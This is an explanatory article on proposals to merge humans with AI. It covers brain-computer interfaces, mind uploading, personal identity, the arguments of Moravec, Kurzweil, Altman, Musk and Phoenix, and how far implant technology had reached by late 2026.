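# Merging humans with AI: the proposals, and whether merging preserves humanity

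## What does it mean to merge with AI?

Merging with AI means joining a human mind and an AI system so closely that the two work as one. The phrase has no settled technical meaning. In *The Merge*, Altman, the head of OpenAI, counts both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot as versions of it. Vance's magazine story, also titled *The Merge*, reserves the word for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Other writers mean mind uploading, which is running a person's mind on a computer by reproducing the workings of the brain. These arrangements do very different things to a brain, so a claim that is true of one, such as that it might kill the person who tries it, can be false of another.

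*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) sorts the ways of enhancing a mind into six groups: brain implants that use AI, drugs, external aids such as phones and diaries, biological methods such as altering genes, conventional methods such as education, and mind uploading. Drugs, biological methods and conventional methods don't need AI, which leaves implants, external aids and uploading. The implant group is still too broad, because a chip that records from healthy brain tissue affects a person differently from one that replaces it. It therefore helps to divide the remaining methods again by how much of the original brain they leave in place.

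Turner and Schneider also imagine a customer in 2045 who walks into a shop called the Center for Mind Design and reads a menu of brain enhancements. Human Calculator gives savant-level mathematical ability, and Zen Garden gives the meditative states of a Zen master. An extract from Schneider's book *Artificial You* adds Hive Mind, a chip that lets the owner experience the innermost thoughts of loved ones. The shop is rumoured to be planning to sell a bundle called "Merge" soon, if clinical trials go well. Over five years, Merge would augment all of the customer's mental functions and transfer them to the cloud (remote computers). The chapter gives no engineering details, but a customer could pass through most of the forms of merging described below before the transfer was complete.

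### Six forms of merger

Reliance on an assistant or chatbot is the mildest form, and a customer in the first week of Merge might have nothing more. It adds a device outside the body and removes nothing from the brain. The user can physically end it by closing the app, but skills they have stopped practising may be harder to recover. Turner and Schneider discuss the writer Nicholas Carr's complaint that people who outsource their memory to a machine also give up part of their intellect and even their identity. They contrast this with the case of a patient with Alzheimer's disease who uses an external device to hold on to memories she is losing, and for whom giving up the device would be a serious loss.

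The international standard *Information technology — Brain-computer interfaces — Vocabulary* (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines a brain-computer interface (BCI) as a direct communication link between the central nervous system and outside hardware and software. A BCI that only reads neural signals, which the standard calls "unidirectional", decodes them to control a device. Some BCIs use removable sensors that rest outside the skull, while others require surgery. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company. Vance reports that a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Software turns the brain activity that goes with an intended movement into commands for a computer.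 The implant does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. It adds an output channel and by design removes no brain tissue, though electrodes that enter the brain can injure small blood vessels. Vance overstates the matter when he writes of AI "fused right into his brain", because the threads carry signals out and any chatbot Arbaugh consults still runs elsewhere.

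An implanted BCI is harder to remove than a headset. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, write that an implant may eventually be removed or left inactive in the head. Even after removal, some components may remain. Scar tissue can bind the electrodes to the brain. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces*, a review of implant materials, warns that pulling out long-term electrodes can tear nerve tissue and cause bleeding, and that there is no agreed procedure for removing them. Some users also come to depend on the device. Xing and colleagues describe a woman who used an implant at home for almost seven years; for more than three of those years, she had no other way to start a conversation. *Consent in flux*, a paper on the ethics of removal, treats a user's report that the device feels "like part of me" as one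 sign that removing it could do harm.

A bidirectional BCI decodes signals from the nervous system and also "writes" to it by stimulating it, so a machine can cause experiences in its user. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* gives the example of paralysed people who move a robotic arm through electrodes in the motor cortex and receive artificial sensation in return. This form of BCI still removes no brain tissue. Xing and colleagues report on five people who received such stimulation for two to ten years. It still produced sensations of touch after ten years in the person with the longest record. On 53 occasions a sensation outlasted the stimulation, usually by less than ten seconds and at most by about nine and a half minutes. Switching off the current therefore undid the effect almost at once. Other writing devices may have lasting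 effects, because some aim to strengthen connections between neurons to help patients recover movement, which is useful only if the change lasts. Hive Mind would have to be a writing device, because it puts another person's thoughts into the customer's experience.

Some implants go further and replace a brain function. Turner and Schneider mention Theodore Berger's laboratory at the University of Southern California, which is developing an artificial hippocampus for people who have trouble forming new memories. In a healthy hippocampus, a region called CA3 sends signals to a neighbouring region, CA1, which passes them on to other areas. The prosthesis records activity in CA3, uses a model fitted to the patient to calculate how CA1 should respond, and stimulates CA1 in that pattern. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes the aim as bypassing the damaged pathway. In *Integrating neural decoding,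 memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count only eight patients who had tried the method, and report an improvement of about 35% on a memory task in which patients had to pick out an image they had seen earlier.

A related experiment shows what "replace" has meant in practice. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) worked with 14 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. The researchers recorded each patient's neural activity for five categories of picture, such as animals and tools, and later played back a fixed stimulation pattern for each category while the patient looked at new pictures. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category,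 with almost two improvements for every decline. Doctors later removed the electrodes from every patient. The prosthesis added signals to the brain without requiring surgeons to remove the tissue it imitated. Replacing living tissue with a chip would be different, because nobody could put the tissue back. Turner and Schneider draw the same line between AI components that supplement intact brain tissue and those that take over from it.

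Gradual replacement swaps every part of the brain for an artificial substitute, one part at a time, until none of the original brain remains. No one can do this today. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the version that philosophers discuss most. A tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron and learns to simulate its behaviour and connections. When the simulation is good enough, the robot replaces the neuron, perhaps sending the processing to a computer by radio. The procedure is then repeated for every other neuron. It could take hours or years, and an engineer might prefer to replace entire brain areas at a time. A patient could stop halfway but could not get the lost neurons back. Merge belongs in this category, since Turner and Schneider say that it replaces parts of the customer's brain with AI components.

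Scan-and-copy uploading builds a separate mind from a recording of a brain. In the destructive version that Chalmers describes, technicians freeze the brain, go through it layer by layer, and record where the neurons are and how they connect. They then load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. If everything works, the result is a brain emulation, a model detailed enough to reproduce what that particular brain did. The process permanently destroys the original brain. In the nondestructive version, a scanner would record the living brain from outside, in more detail than Chalmers thought any technology on the horizon could capture. This version doesn't fit well in a list ordered by loss, because it removes nothing. The person keeps an intact brain, and a second being now runs on a computer. Deleting that being would undo the copying, but might amount to killing someone if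 it has experiences of its own.

### Substrate, consciousness and personal identity

A substrate is the physical material that carries out a mind's processes. Neurons are the substrate of every human mind so far, and silicon chips are the usual proposed alternative. Advocates of uploading compare the mind to a program that can run on different hardware. Whether that comparison holds depends on which features of a mind come from its material and which come from its organisation. Chalmers illustrates the distinction with two examples: a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. Assistants and BCIs that only read brain activity do not change the substrate. Gradual replacement changes it piece by piece, and scan-and-copy uploading uses a new one from the start.

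Consciousness here means having experiences, such as tasting coffee or feeling a headache, and is separate from intelligence. Chalmers argues that someone who knew everything about a system's physical structure could work out how it behaves and how intelligent it is, but would still seem to face the question of whether it feels anything. No instrument can currently settle that question. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. If an upload made from someone's brain scan were a zombie, it would still tell that person's jokes and insist that it was enjoying itself. Whether an upload would be a zombie depends on disputed theories of consciousness.

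Personal identity concerns what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time. "The same" can mean exactly alike or one and the same individual. Chalmers illustrates the difference with a molecule-for-molecule twin, who would share all of his qualities without being him. If someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not keep him alive. Philosophers call the two qualitatively identical and numerically distinct. Conversely, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, an adult who points to a child in an old class photograph and says "That's me" may have little in common with the child but claims to be the same individual. When friends say that someone became "a different person" after an illness, they mean that her character changed, which makes sense only if she is still the same individual. The Routledge Encyclopedia of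 Philosophy (2017) likewise separates everyday judgments about character from the question of what makes someone a single entity over time. Theories of personal identity disagree about whether remaining the same individual requires the same brain, the right kind of psychological continuity, or something else.

### Survival of the person, of experience and of humanity

"Would we survive a merger?" can mean at least three things: whether the person who signed up for Merge still exists at the end of the five years, whether the resulting system has any experience, or whether humanity as a whole, including its descendants, continues.

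Turner and Schneider raise the possibility that an uploaded copy could be conscious without being the person who underwent the procedure. Its memories would lead it to believe it was that person, so its sincere testimony would not settle the matter. The opposite case, in which the person continues without consciousness, is harder to describe, and philosophers disagree about whether it is possible. Some hold that a human being in an irreversible vegetative state, with no mental life left, is still the individual who fell ill. Chalmers says that if his upload were not conscious, he would arguably not exist at all, or would exist only in a "zombified" way.

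The fate of humanity does not follow from either of these. Humanity outlives its individual members, so the death of a customer at the Center for Mind Design would not threaten it. But if everyone bought Merge and survived, fully conscious, with no human body left, whether humanity had survived would depend on whether the word refers to a biological species or to something that uploaded people could carry on. Schneider lists merger through accumulated enhancements as one way synthetic beings could supplant organic ones. "Humanity" can also mean the quality of being human, and Turner and Schneider report the worry that radical enhancement would take this away by removing the limitations and vulnerabilities that keep people humble. That worry can arise even when nobody's existence is in doubt. For example, a critic might ask how much of a human life is left to someone who consults a chatbot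 before every decision, even though that person is in no danger of being replaced by a copy.

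## Who proposes merging, and for what reasons?

People have proposed merging with AI for two main reasons. Some see it as the next stage of an evolutionary process that began long before computers. Others see it as protection against superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual domain. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil gave the evolutionary reason decades before ChatGPT. Altman and Musk put more weight on protection, and D. Scott Phoenix, an AI entrepreneur, combined the two in a 2026 TED talk. None of them lays out premises and a conclusion in order, so the numbered arguments below are reconstructions and include some premises that the speaker relies on but doesn't state.

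### Evolution beyond the body

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out his view in a paper for a 1987 workshop on artificial life and at greater length in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that life began with clay crystals that copied themselves. In this theory, the crystals came to use carbon molecules, which eventually copied themselves well enough to do without the clay. Moravec thought human culture was now replacing DNA as DNA had once replaced clay. People already pass on languages, skills and tools outside their genes, and he argued that once machines can maintain and improve that inheritance by themselves, it will no longer depend on human bodies. He estimated that a computer would need about ten trillion calculations per second to match a human brain, a speed he expected supercomputers to reach by 2010 and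 personal computers by 2030.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution can work through any medium that stores and copies information, and a faster medium displaces a slower one.
2. Human culture is already such a medium, and intelligent machines will be able to carry it on without human help.
3. Machines can improve much faster than human bodies can.
4. Machines that inherit human culture are humanity's descendants, much as children are.

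Conclusion: machines will displace biological humans, and humans can look on this with a parent's pride.

Premise 4 let Moravec write cheerfully about a future in which people live off the machines' labour for a while and then fade away like aged parents. Nobody has to merge for this to happen. In *Mind Children*, merging is an option for individuals who want to go along with the machines, and Moravec describes several ways to do it. The most famous is gradual replacement, in which a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures a thin layer of brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to try out the program in place of the tissue. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes that layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer.

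Another of his methods starts as a brain-computer interface. Surgeons connect a computer to the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The computer monitors the signals between the halves, learns to predict them, and begins to add its own. As the brain ages and fails, the computer takes over its functions, so the mind is already in the computer when the brain dies. A device that at first adds to the brain therefore comes to replace it without further surgery.

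Kurzweil, an inventor and AI researcher at Google, tells a similar history but gives living people a larger role in its ending. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divides the history of the universe into six epochs by where information resides, first in atoms, then in DNA, brains and technology. In the fifth epoch human intelligence merges with human technology, and in the sixth the combined intelligence spreads through the universe. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Kurzweil predicted in that book that AI would reach the human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially because people use each generation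 of tools to build the next.

He added a more personal reason in September 2026, when he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants to read and stimulate the brain with nanoparticles taken through the nose. Subsense is still at the stage of laboratory work and experiments on mice. "The whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers," Kurzweil said at the company's event, which Oreskovic (2026) describes in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. He complained that phones and other external devices slow down people's access to AI. Put together with the books, the argument is this:

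1. Machine intelligence will match human intelligence around 2029 and will then go far beyond it.
2. Biological brains cannot improve at anything like the same rate.
3. Humans are by nature beings who go beyond their limits.
4. Connecting brains directly to machine intelligence would let humans keep doing so.

Conclusion: humans will merge with AI, and by merging they will carry on being what they are.

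Most of this is forecast. Premise 3 is the reason to welcome it, and that premise depends on how Kurzweil defines a human being. His definition also matters to the question of whether humanity would survive merging.

The form of merger Kurzweil describes changes with the date. At Subsense he said that "we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain". In a *Guardian* interview, which the forum post *Mobile phone in our brain and merging with computers* quotes, he described the result as "like having your phone, but in your brain", with questions going to the cloud and answers coming back instantly. This would be a bidirectional brain-computer interface (BCI) that leaves the brain whole. In his 2024 book, nanobots (microscopic robots) would link the upper layers of the cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The artificial part of each person's thinking would then grow until only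 a small fraction was biological. Kurzweil also forecasts scan-and-copy uploading, and he sees all of these as part of a single trend.

Kurzweil sees merging mainly as destiny, but he also presents it as a kind of safety. *The Singularity Is Near* argues that nobody can reliably control a greater intelligence from outside. Kurzweil answers that people will carry AI in their bodies and brains, and that it will reflect human values because it will be human. Moravec offers no such reassurance, and in his account people who decline to merge are left behind.

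### One team instead of two species

Altman's short essay *The Merge* dates from 2017, two years after he helped to found OpenAI. He wrote that guesses in Silicon Valley for the year of the merge mostly fell between 2025 and 2075, and that it had become less a moment than a gradual process already under way. Its central argument takes up only a few sentences:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, someone will build superhuman AI.
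2. Humans and superhuman AI would then be like two species that both want to be dominant "on the planet and beyond".
3. Only one species can be dominant.
4. Two species that want the same thing, when only one can have it, will come into conflict.
5. If humans and AI merged into one team whose members all cared about each other's well-being, there would be no second species to fight.

Conclusion: a merge is probably the best outcome humans can hope for.

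The argument also depends on the premise that humans would lose the conflict, or at least suffer badly in it. Altman comes close to saying this when he suggests that an AI might find the differences between humans and bonobos hardly worth discussing. He doesn't say why an AI would want dominance. The discussion of protection from superintelligence covers whether one team would be safer.

Altman uses the word "merge" unusually loosely. In his essay, people have already started merging, because phones direct what they do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He says he got "extremely addicted to the internet" before he made an effort to resist. Friendship with a chatbot fits the essay because friends care for one another, which is the subject of premise 5. Electrodes fit because they bring people and AI into closer contact. Altman moves between shared goals and close contact without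 explaining how one would produce the other.

Altman also makes an evolutionary argument. He writes that humans will be the first species to design their own descendants, and can either work out a successful merge or serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. The image resembles Moravec's ageing parents, but Altman treats this outcome as a failure to avoid. He favours merging mainly for safety, but also appeals to destiny because he thinks nobody can stop the technologies that make some kind of merger or replacement likely.

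His personal plans have covered a similar range. In 2018 Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Altman had paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list of Nectome. The startup proposed to preserve customers' brains chemically, which would kill them, so that someone might one day upload their minds. Nobody can yet upload a brain, so the headline of Komando (2026), *Musk wants a chip in your skull*, overstates the deposit when it says Altman "paid to have his brain uploaded". By August 2025 he wanted something much milder. At a press dinner that Sources describes in *Altman taps leading researcher for BCI startup Merge Labs*, he said he would not accept an implant that kills neurons, as he believed Neuralink's did. He wanted to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and added, "Maybe I want read-only." A read-only device would pass his thoughts to the chatbot,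 but he would still have to read or hear the answer.

### Keeping up with the machines

Musk, who co-founded Neuralink in 2016, has given the most detailed account of the obstacle to merging, which he thinks is bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between a brain and a computer each second. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, he compared the roughly 10 bits per second that a person can type with the trillion bits per second at which computers communicate. In remarks quoted by Teslarati, he said a high-bandwidth interface to the brain might bring about a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence that "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep a more capable AI under human control, and the usefulness problem is what use people will be when machines do everything better.

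The danger itself is clearest in a 2018 television interview, which Axios' *Elon Musk* reports. Musk said that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the others into small habitats, and that the same could happen to humans. He added that regulation moves too slowly to keep up with AI. With the bandwidth claim, this gives the following argument:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than humans, and nobody is in a position to stop it.
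2. A species that is much less intelligent than another loses control of its own fate.
3. Humans could avoid this by forming a symbiosis with AI, in which human wishes went on guiding what the combined system does.
4. The main obstacle to such a symbiosis is that people exchange information with computers too slowly.
5. Brain implants can make the exchange much faster.

Conclusion: humans should develop brain implants and eventually use them to merge with AI.

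In the same interview, Musk also gave a political reason for merging. He wanted a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not hold a monopoly on it in purely digital form. This reason applies even if AI never turns against anyone, because the threat comes from other people who own AI. Implants would help by giving their owners a share of the same power, but only if a large part of the population had them.

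Musk's figures for human bandwidth vary because some are averages and others are peaks. In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, quoted in MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, he put the average at less than one bit per second over a whole day, including the hours when a person is asleep or silent. That is less than about 11 kilobytes a day. On 23 September 2026 he told Chinese state television that the human peak is about 100 bits per second, as the business news site 每经网 reported in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). Even at that peak, a person would need more than 300 years to send what a trillion-bit connection carries in one second. Musk said that, for an AI, communicating with a human would be like a human talking to a tree. All of these figures measure output, such as speech or typing. People take in information much faster, for example through their eyes, so the bottleneck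 Musk describes is mostly in output, which a device that reads brain signals would speed up.

Musk changed his argument in the September interview, saying that the slow connection would be a problem even if AI were friendly and willing to serve people. He also said that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment of humans and machines. Alignment usually means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In this version of the argument, the implant would help a friendly AI understand its users, which is a more modest goal than solving the control problem. According to *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), an article on 凤凰网, Neuralink has the more combative aim of turning people into part-machine beings who can process information fast enough to compete with AI. The article also reports that Musk concedes present devices fall far short of the bandwidth he wants.

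Two months earlier, in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, he had sounded resigned. He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten, and compared their position to that of chimpanzees. "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point," he said. He thought the most likely result was great abundance. In 2018 he had described merging as necessary to overcome an existential threat, and had thought Neuralink's symbiosis was "probably on the order of a decade" away.

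Musk's merger, like Altman's, begins outside the body. He told Axios that phones and computers already form a "tertiary layer" on their owners' thinking. The next stage is a chip with fine wires in the skull, followed by symbiosis. He also expects medical uses along the way, and in 2018 he spoke of bypassing damaged spinal cords and restoring old people's memories. In 2024 he still called symbiosis the long-term goal (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*), but he put medical use first and augmentation later. *Elon Musk says Neuralink's brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes his October 2026 plans for one implant for paralysis and another for blindness, and his hope that later technology will let people walk and use their hands again. A patient might want any of these without caring about superintelligence.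 Musk proposes the full merger mainly for safety, and he rarely describes it as something humanity is meant to do.

### The mitochondria comparison

In a talk at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2026, Phoenix, who had spent years building AI before he took up merging, called the merger of humans and AI "the next major transition" in the history of life. His model was an event roughly two billion years ago. According to Recall's summary of the talk, *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), life was mostly single-celled when some bacteria began to photosynthesise and release oxygen, which caused a mass extinction. The same upheaval led to a merger of cells that produced mitochondria, the structures that supply complex cells with most of their energy.

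Biologists generally think this merger began when one cell took in a bacterium that could use oxygen, and the bacterium survived inside it. Over time, most of the bacterium's genes disappeared or moved into the host's DNA, and its descendants can no longer live on their own. The host gained an energy supply, and all animals and plants descend from such cells. This history explains the slogan in TED's description of Phoenix's talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, that people need to "eat the AI".

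The second part of his case is about offices. Listeners will one day put a computer chip in their brains, Phoenix predicted, in remarks from a Politico article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. A colleague will get one first. Others will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in, because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". The two parts fit together like this:

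1. When life's environment changed drastically in the past, some organisms survived and became more complex by merging with others that were suited to the new conditions.
2. AI is changing the human environment just as drastically.
3. People who take AI into themselves will outcompete people who don't.
4. If humans don't take AI into themselves, they risk the fate of the organisms that the oxygen killed.

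Conclusion: humans will come under strong pressure to merge with AI, and should do so on terms that make AI a part of them.

Phoenix presents merging as both a way to stay safe and a destiny. In premise 3, the pressure to merge comes from other people, whereas Altman and Musk worry about pressure from AI itself. Pressure from other people would exist even if AI had no goals of its own, as long as employers preferred workers with chips. The chip in the office example is a brain-computer interface, which might leave the brain intact. The cell merger went much further, because neither partner could live without the other afterwards. A human equivalent would be closer to gradual replacement.

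The comparison also depends on who is the host. In Phoenix's slogan, humans eat AI, which becomes the mitochondrion. Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, uses the same episode to support what he calls AI symbiosis, but he suggests that human thinking will find a new role as one component of something bigger, as ancient microbes did when they became parts of larger organisms. His version doesn't require a chip either, since people and machines can come to depend on each other while remaining physically separate.

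### From rival species to better interfaces

Merge Labs, a company based on Altman's idea, launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman, who runs OpenAI, as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". The *Financial Times* had reported in August 2025 that he would not invest his own money, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026).

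Two of the other founders, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, had worked with Altman on World, a project to verify people's identities online. The other three, Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, are researchers who wanted interfaces that reach more of the brain with less surgery. Norman and Aflalo had been using ultrasound to observe brain activity at the non-profit Forest Neurotech. Around September 2024, a Core Memory journalist, who wrote *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, put Norman in touch with Altman. Merge Labs now hopes to combine ultrasound with proteins that would make neural activity easier to detect, and its founders say the work will probably take many years.

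Merge Labs says its mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence in order to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI says it invested in the company because technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. On this reasoning, a brain-computer interface is the successor to the keyboard and the touchscreen. OpenAI's statement does not mention dominance, conflict or survival. OpenAI also expects AI systems to interpret the user's intentions from limited and noisy brain signals, so the user would rely on an AI to read a thought as well as to respond to it.

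Blania's own reason lies between this and the older arguments. He told Core Memory that if very capable AI is coming, people need a way to use it to become more creative and understand more. He considers a device for this "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans). He worries that without the device, AI would mean little to the people living alongside it. Like Neuralink, Merge Labs plans to begin with patients. Norman sees no sharp boundary between restoring a lost function and adding a new one, and Shapiro says the team is designing something its members would want to use themselves.

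Altman's language about AI in general has changed in the same direction. In April 2026, he wrote in *Our principles* that AI would give people "more capability and agency" (Altman, 2026). Around the start of May, he wrote on X that OpenAI wanted its tools to "augment and elevate people" and did not want to build "entities to replace them" (The CSR Journal, *Sam Altman Warns AI Could Displace Jobs but Create New Opportunities*). In June's *Built for broad benefit*, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They also wrote that automating everything "is not the future we want" (TechRadar, *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*).

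In 2017 Altman described AI as something like a second species that humans would have to join. A tool doesn't want to dominate anyone, so if AI remains a tool, the second premise of *The Merge* fails and people have no rival. But the May post was about employment, and it doesn't mention brain interfaces or withdraw anything he wrote about merging. Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* discusses the post alongside a run of layoffs and quotes his view that "jobs doomerism" is probably wrong in the long term. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and called the development of superintelligent AI hugely positive.

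In Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, the economics writer Noah Smith gives a commercial explanation for the new tone. Polls had turned against AI, politicians were discussing regulation and even nationalisation, and a company that promised to augment people would be easier to like than one that promised to replace them. He adds that the change is less abrupt than it looks, because Altman had been predicting new kinds of work for humans since at least 2024. Even if some of the people repeating the slogan don't believe it yet, Smith thinks it could lead researchers to think of AI as a tool and start to build it differently.

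## How close are implants and brain emulation to a merger?

At the end of 2026, the best implants carry commands out of a paralysed person's brain about as fast as a healthy hand can work a mouse. Implants that write to the brain produce only simple sensations. No one has emulated the brain of any mammal, and the six forms of merger stand very unevenly:

| Form of merger | Position at the end of 2026 |
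|---|---|
| Reliance on an assistant or chatbot | In everyday use |
| BCI that only reads | Implants in clinical trials, with about 100 recipients worldwide |
| Bidirectional BCI | Small trials in patients, mostly producing sensations of touch |
| Implant that replaces a brain function | A few small memory experiments, none of which removed the tissue the device imitated |
| Gradual replacement | No demonstrated route |
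| Scan-and-copy uploading | No demonstrated route for a human; simplified simulations of a fruit fly's brain exist |

### From a firing neuron to a moving cursor

Before his operation, Noland Arbaugh used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. Vance describes the implant that replaced the stick as the size of a quarter, with wires hanging from one end. It has 1,024 electrodes spread along 64 flexible threads.

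When a neuron fires, its voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second, and an electrode close to the cell picks up a faint trace of the jump, called a spike. The chip in the implant amplifies the signal from each electrode and samples it roughly 20,000 times a second. Most of the recording is background noise, so the chip searches it for the brief, sharp shape of a spike. It transmits only a summary of the spikes, because a Bluetooth connection is far too slow to carry the raw recording.

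A program called a decoder turns the spikes into movement. Many neurons in the motor cortex fire faster when a person intends to move in one direction and slower when the person intends the opposite. To learn these preferences, the software records activity while the user tries to move towards targets on a screen. The simplest kind of decoder then fits a weighted sum:

v = Wr + b

Here r lists each electrode's recent spike count, and v is the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed. W is a table of weights, and b is a constant correction. If an electrode picks up spikes mainly when the user intends to move the cursor right, its count gets a large positive weight for horizontal speed. Many newer decoders also compute v from r, but use neural networks, which can capture less regular relationships. The software repeats the calculation many times a second and detects clicks separately. The user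 watches the cursor and corrects its course, as anyone does with a mouse.

The decoder estimates which way Arbaugh is trying to move, and he uses it to steer the cursor. Nothing in this process identifies his wish to move his bishop.

Speech implants work in a similar way. Their electrodes sit in brain areas that control the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box, and the user tries to say a sentence aloud. The decoder estimates which speech sounds the user is attempting, and a language model picks the likeliest words. This approach has brought most of the recent gains in speed. *Implantable BCIs for Restoring Communication* (Willett, 2025) reports a speed of 8 words per minute for point-and-click typing in 2017, before researchers moved on to decoding handwriting in 2021 and speech from 2023. Decoding attempted speech is still some way from reading private thoughts, because the user has to try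 to speak.

### Speed, reliability and number of users

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) counted 21 people in Neuralink's trials in January. By November the company had more than 30 participants, according to Silverman, and the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study used to seek permission to sell a device. The approval covers only the trial, and the implant is still experimental. When Neuralink had seven implanted users, Neurotech Reports put it far behind the older firm Blackrock Neurotech. Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) reports an estimate by Will Biederman, who designed the chip in Neuralink's first implants, that only about a hundred people have received implanted BCIs of any kind.

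The best reported cursor speed is 11.32 bits per second, which Neuralink announced around the start of October. Antipov (2026) explains in *Рекорд мозга* that the score combines the speed and accuracy with which a user selects targets. One common formula subtracts wrong selections from correct ones, multiplies the result by the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible targets, and divides by the time taken. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct choice is worth just under 10 bits, so a score of 11.32 would mean a little more than one correct choice per second.

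Tesla North gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the usual range for able-bodied people with a mouse. Laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, so the comparison is rough, but it gives a fair idea of what a healthy customer could expect. Such an implant greatly helps someone who cannot move, but someone with working hands would undergo brain surgery for control roughly like that of a slightly better mouse. Musk's argument for merging depends on implants that carry information much faster than the body can, and no one has yet shown that an implant can do this.

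Software also contributed a good deal to the record. The signals from individual neurons shift over time, so a decoder makes more mistakes within days. To counter this drift, Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings from its participants. Antipov reports that with the new model, some decoders lasted for weeks instead of days, and some users needed about ten minutes of recalibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. Neuralink also showed a mode in which the cursor jumps straight to the target that the software predicts the user wants.

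Results for speech are similar. On 28 October Neuralink reported that a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, had reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use. People usually talk at around 150. The system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got about one word in 17 wrong. The trial will enrol about six people, mainly to count harmful events over 12 months and secondarily to measure speech performance, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). Neuralink has not said whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was speaking freely. The speed is not new, as 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*. A team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 words per minute in 2023. The accuracy is a clearer advance, since a Stanford system with the same size of vocabulary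 got almost a quarter of words wrong that year. Typing has also improved. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two people who reached up to 22 words per minute.

The strongest evidence that anyone can live with such a device comes from Casey Harrell, who has ALS and received a speech implant from researchers at the University of California, Davis. He used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he produced two million words without researchers present and that he works full time. His speed was 56 words per minute, with 99% accuracy in controlled tests. Over all the hours of use, he averaged only about nine words per minute, because nobody talks without a break. Musk makes a similar point about daily averages,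 and the figure suggests that device speed is not the only limit on how much a person communicates.

Arbaugh's implant nearly failed in the weeks after his operation, when many of the threads pulled back out of the brain tissue and most of his electrodes stopped giving useful signals. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* puts the failures at 80 to 85%, which would leave him with about 150 to 200 working electrodes. Neuralink adjusted the software to get more from the remaining electrodes, and Arbaugh later beat his earlier performance, according to Live in the Future. Surgeons changed the procedure for the second patient, and the threads stayed in place, but Musk estimated that only about 400 of that patient's 1,024 electrodes were providing signals.

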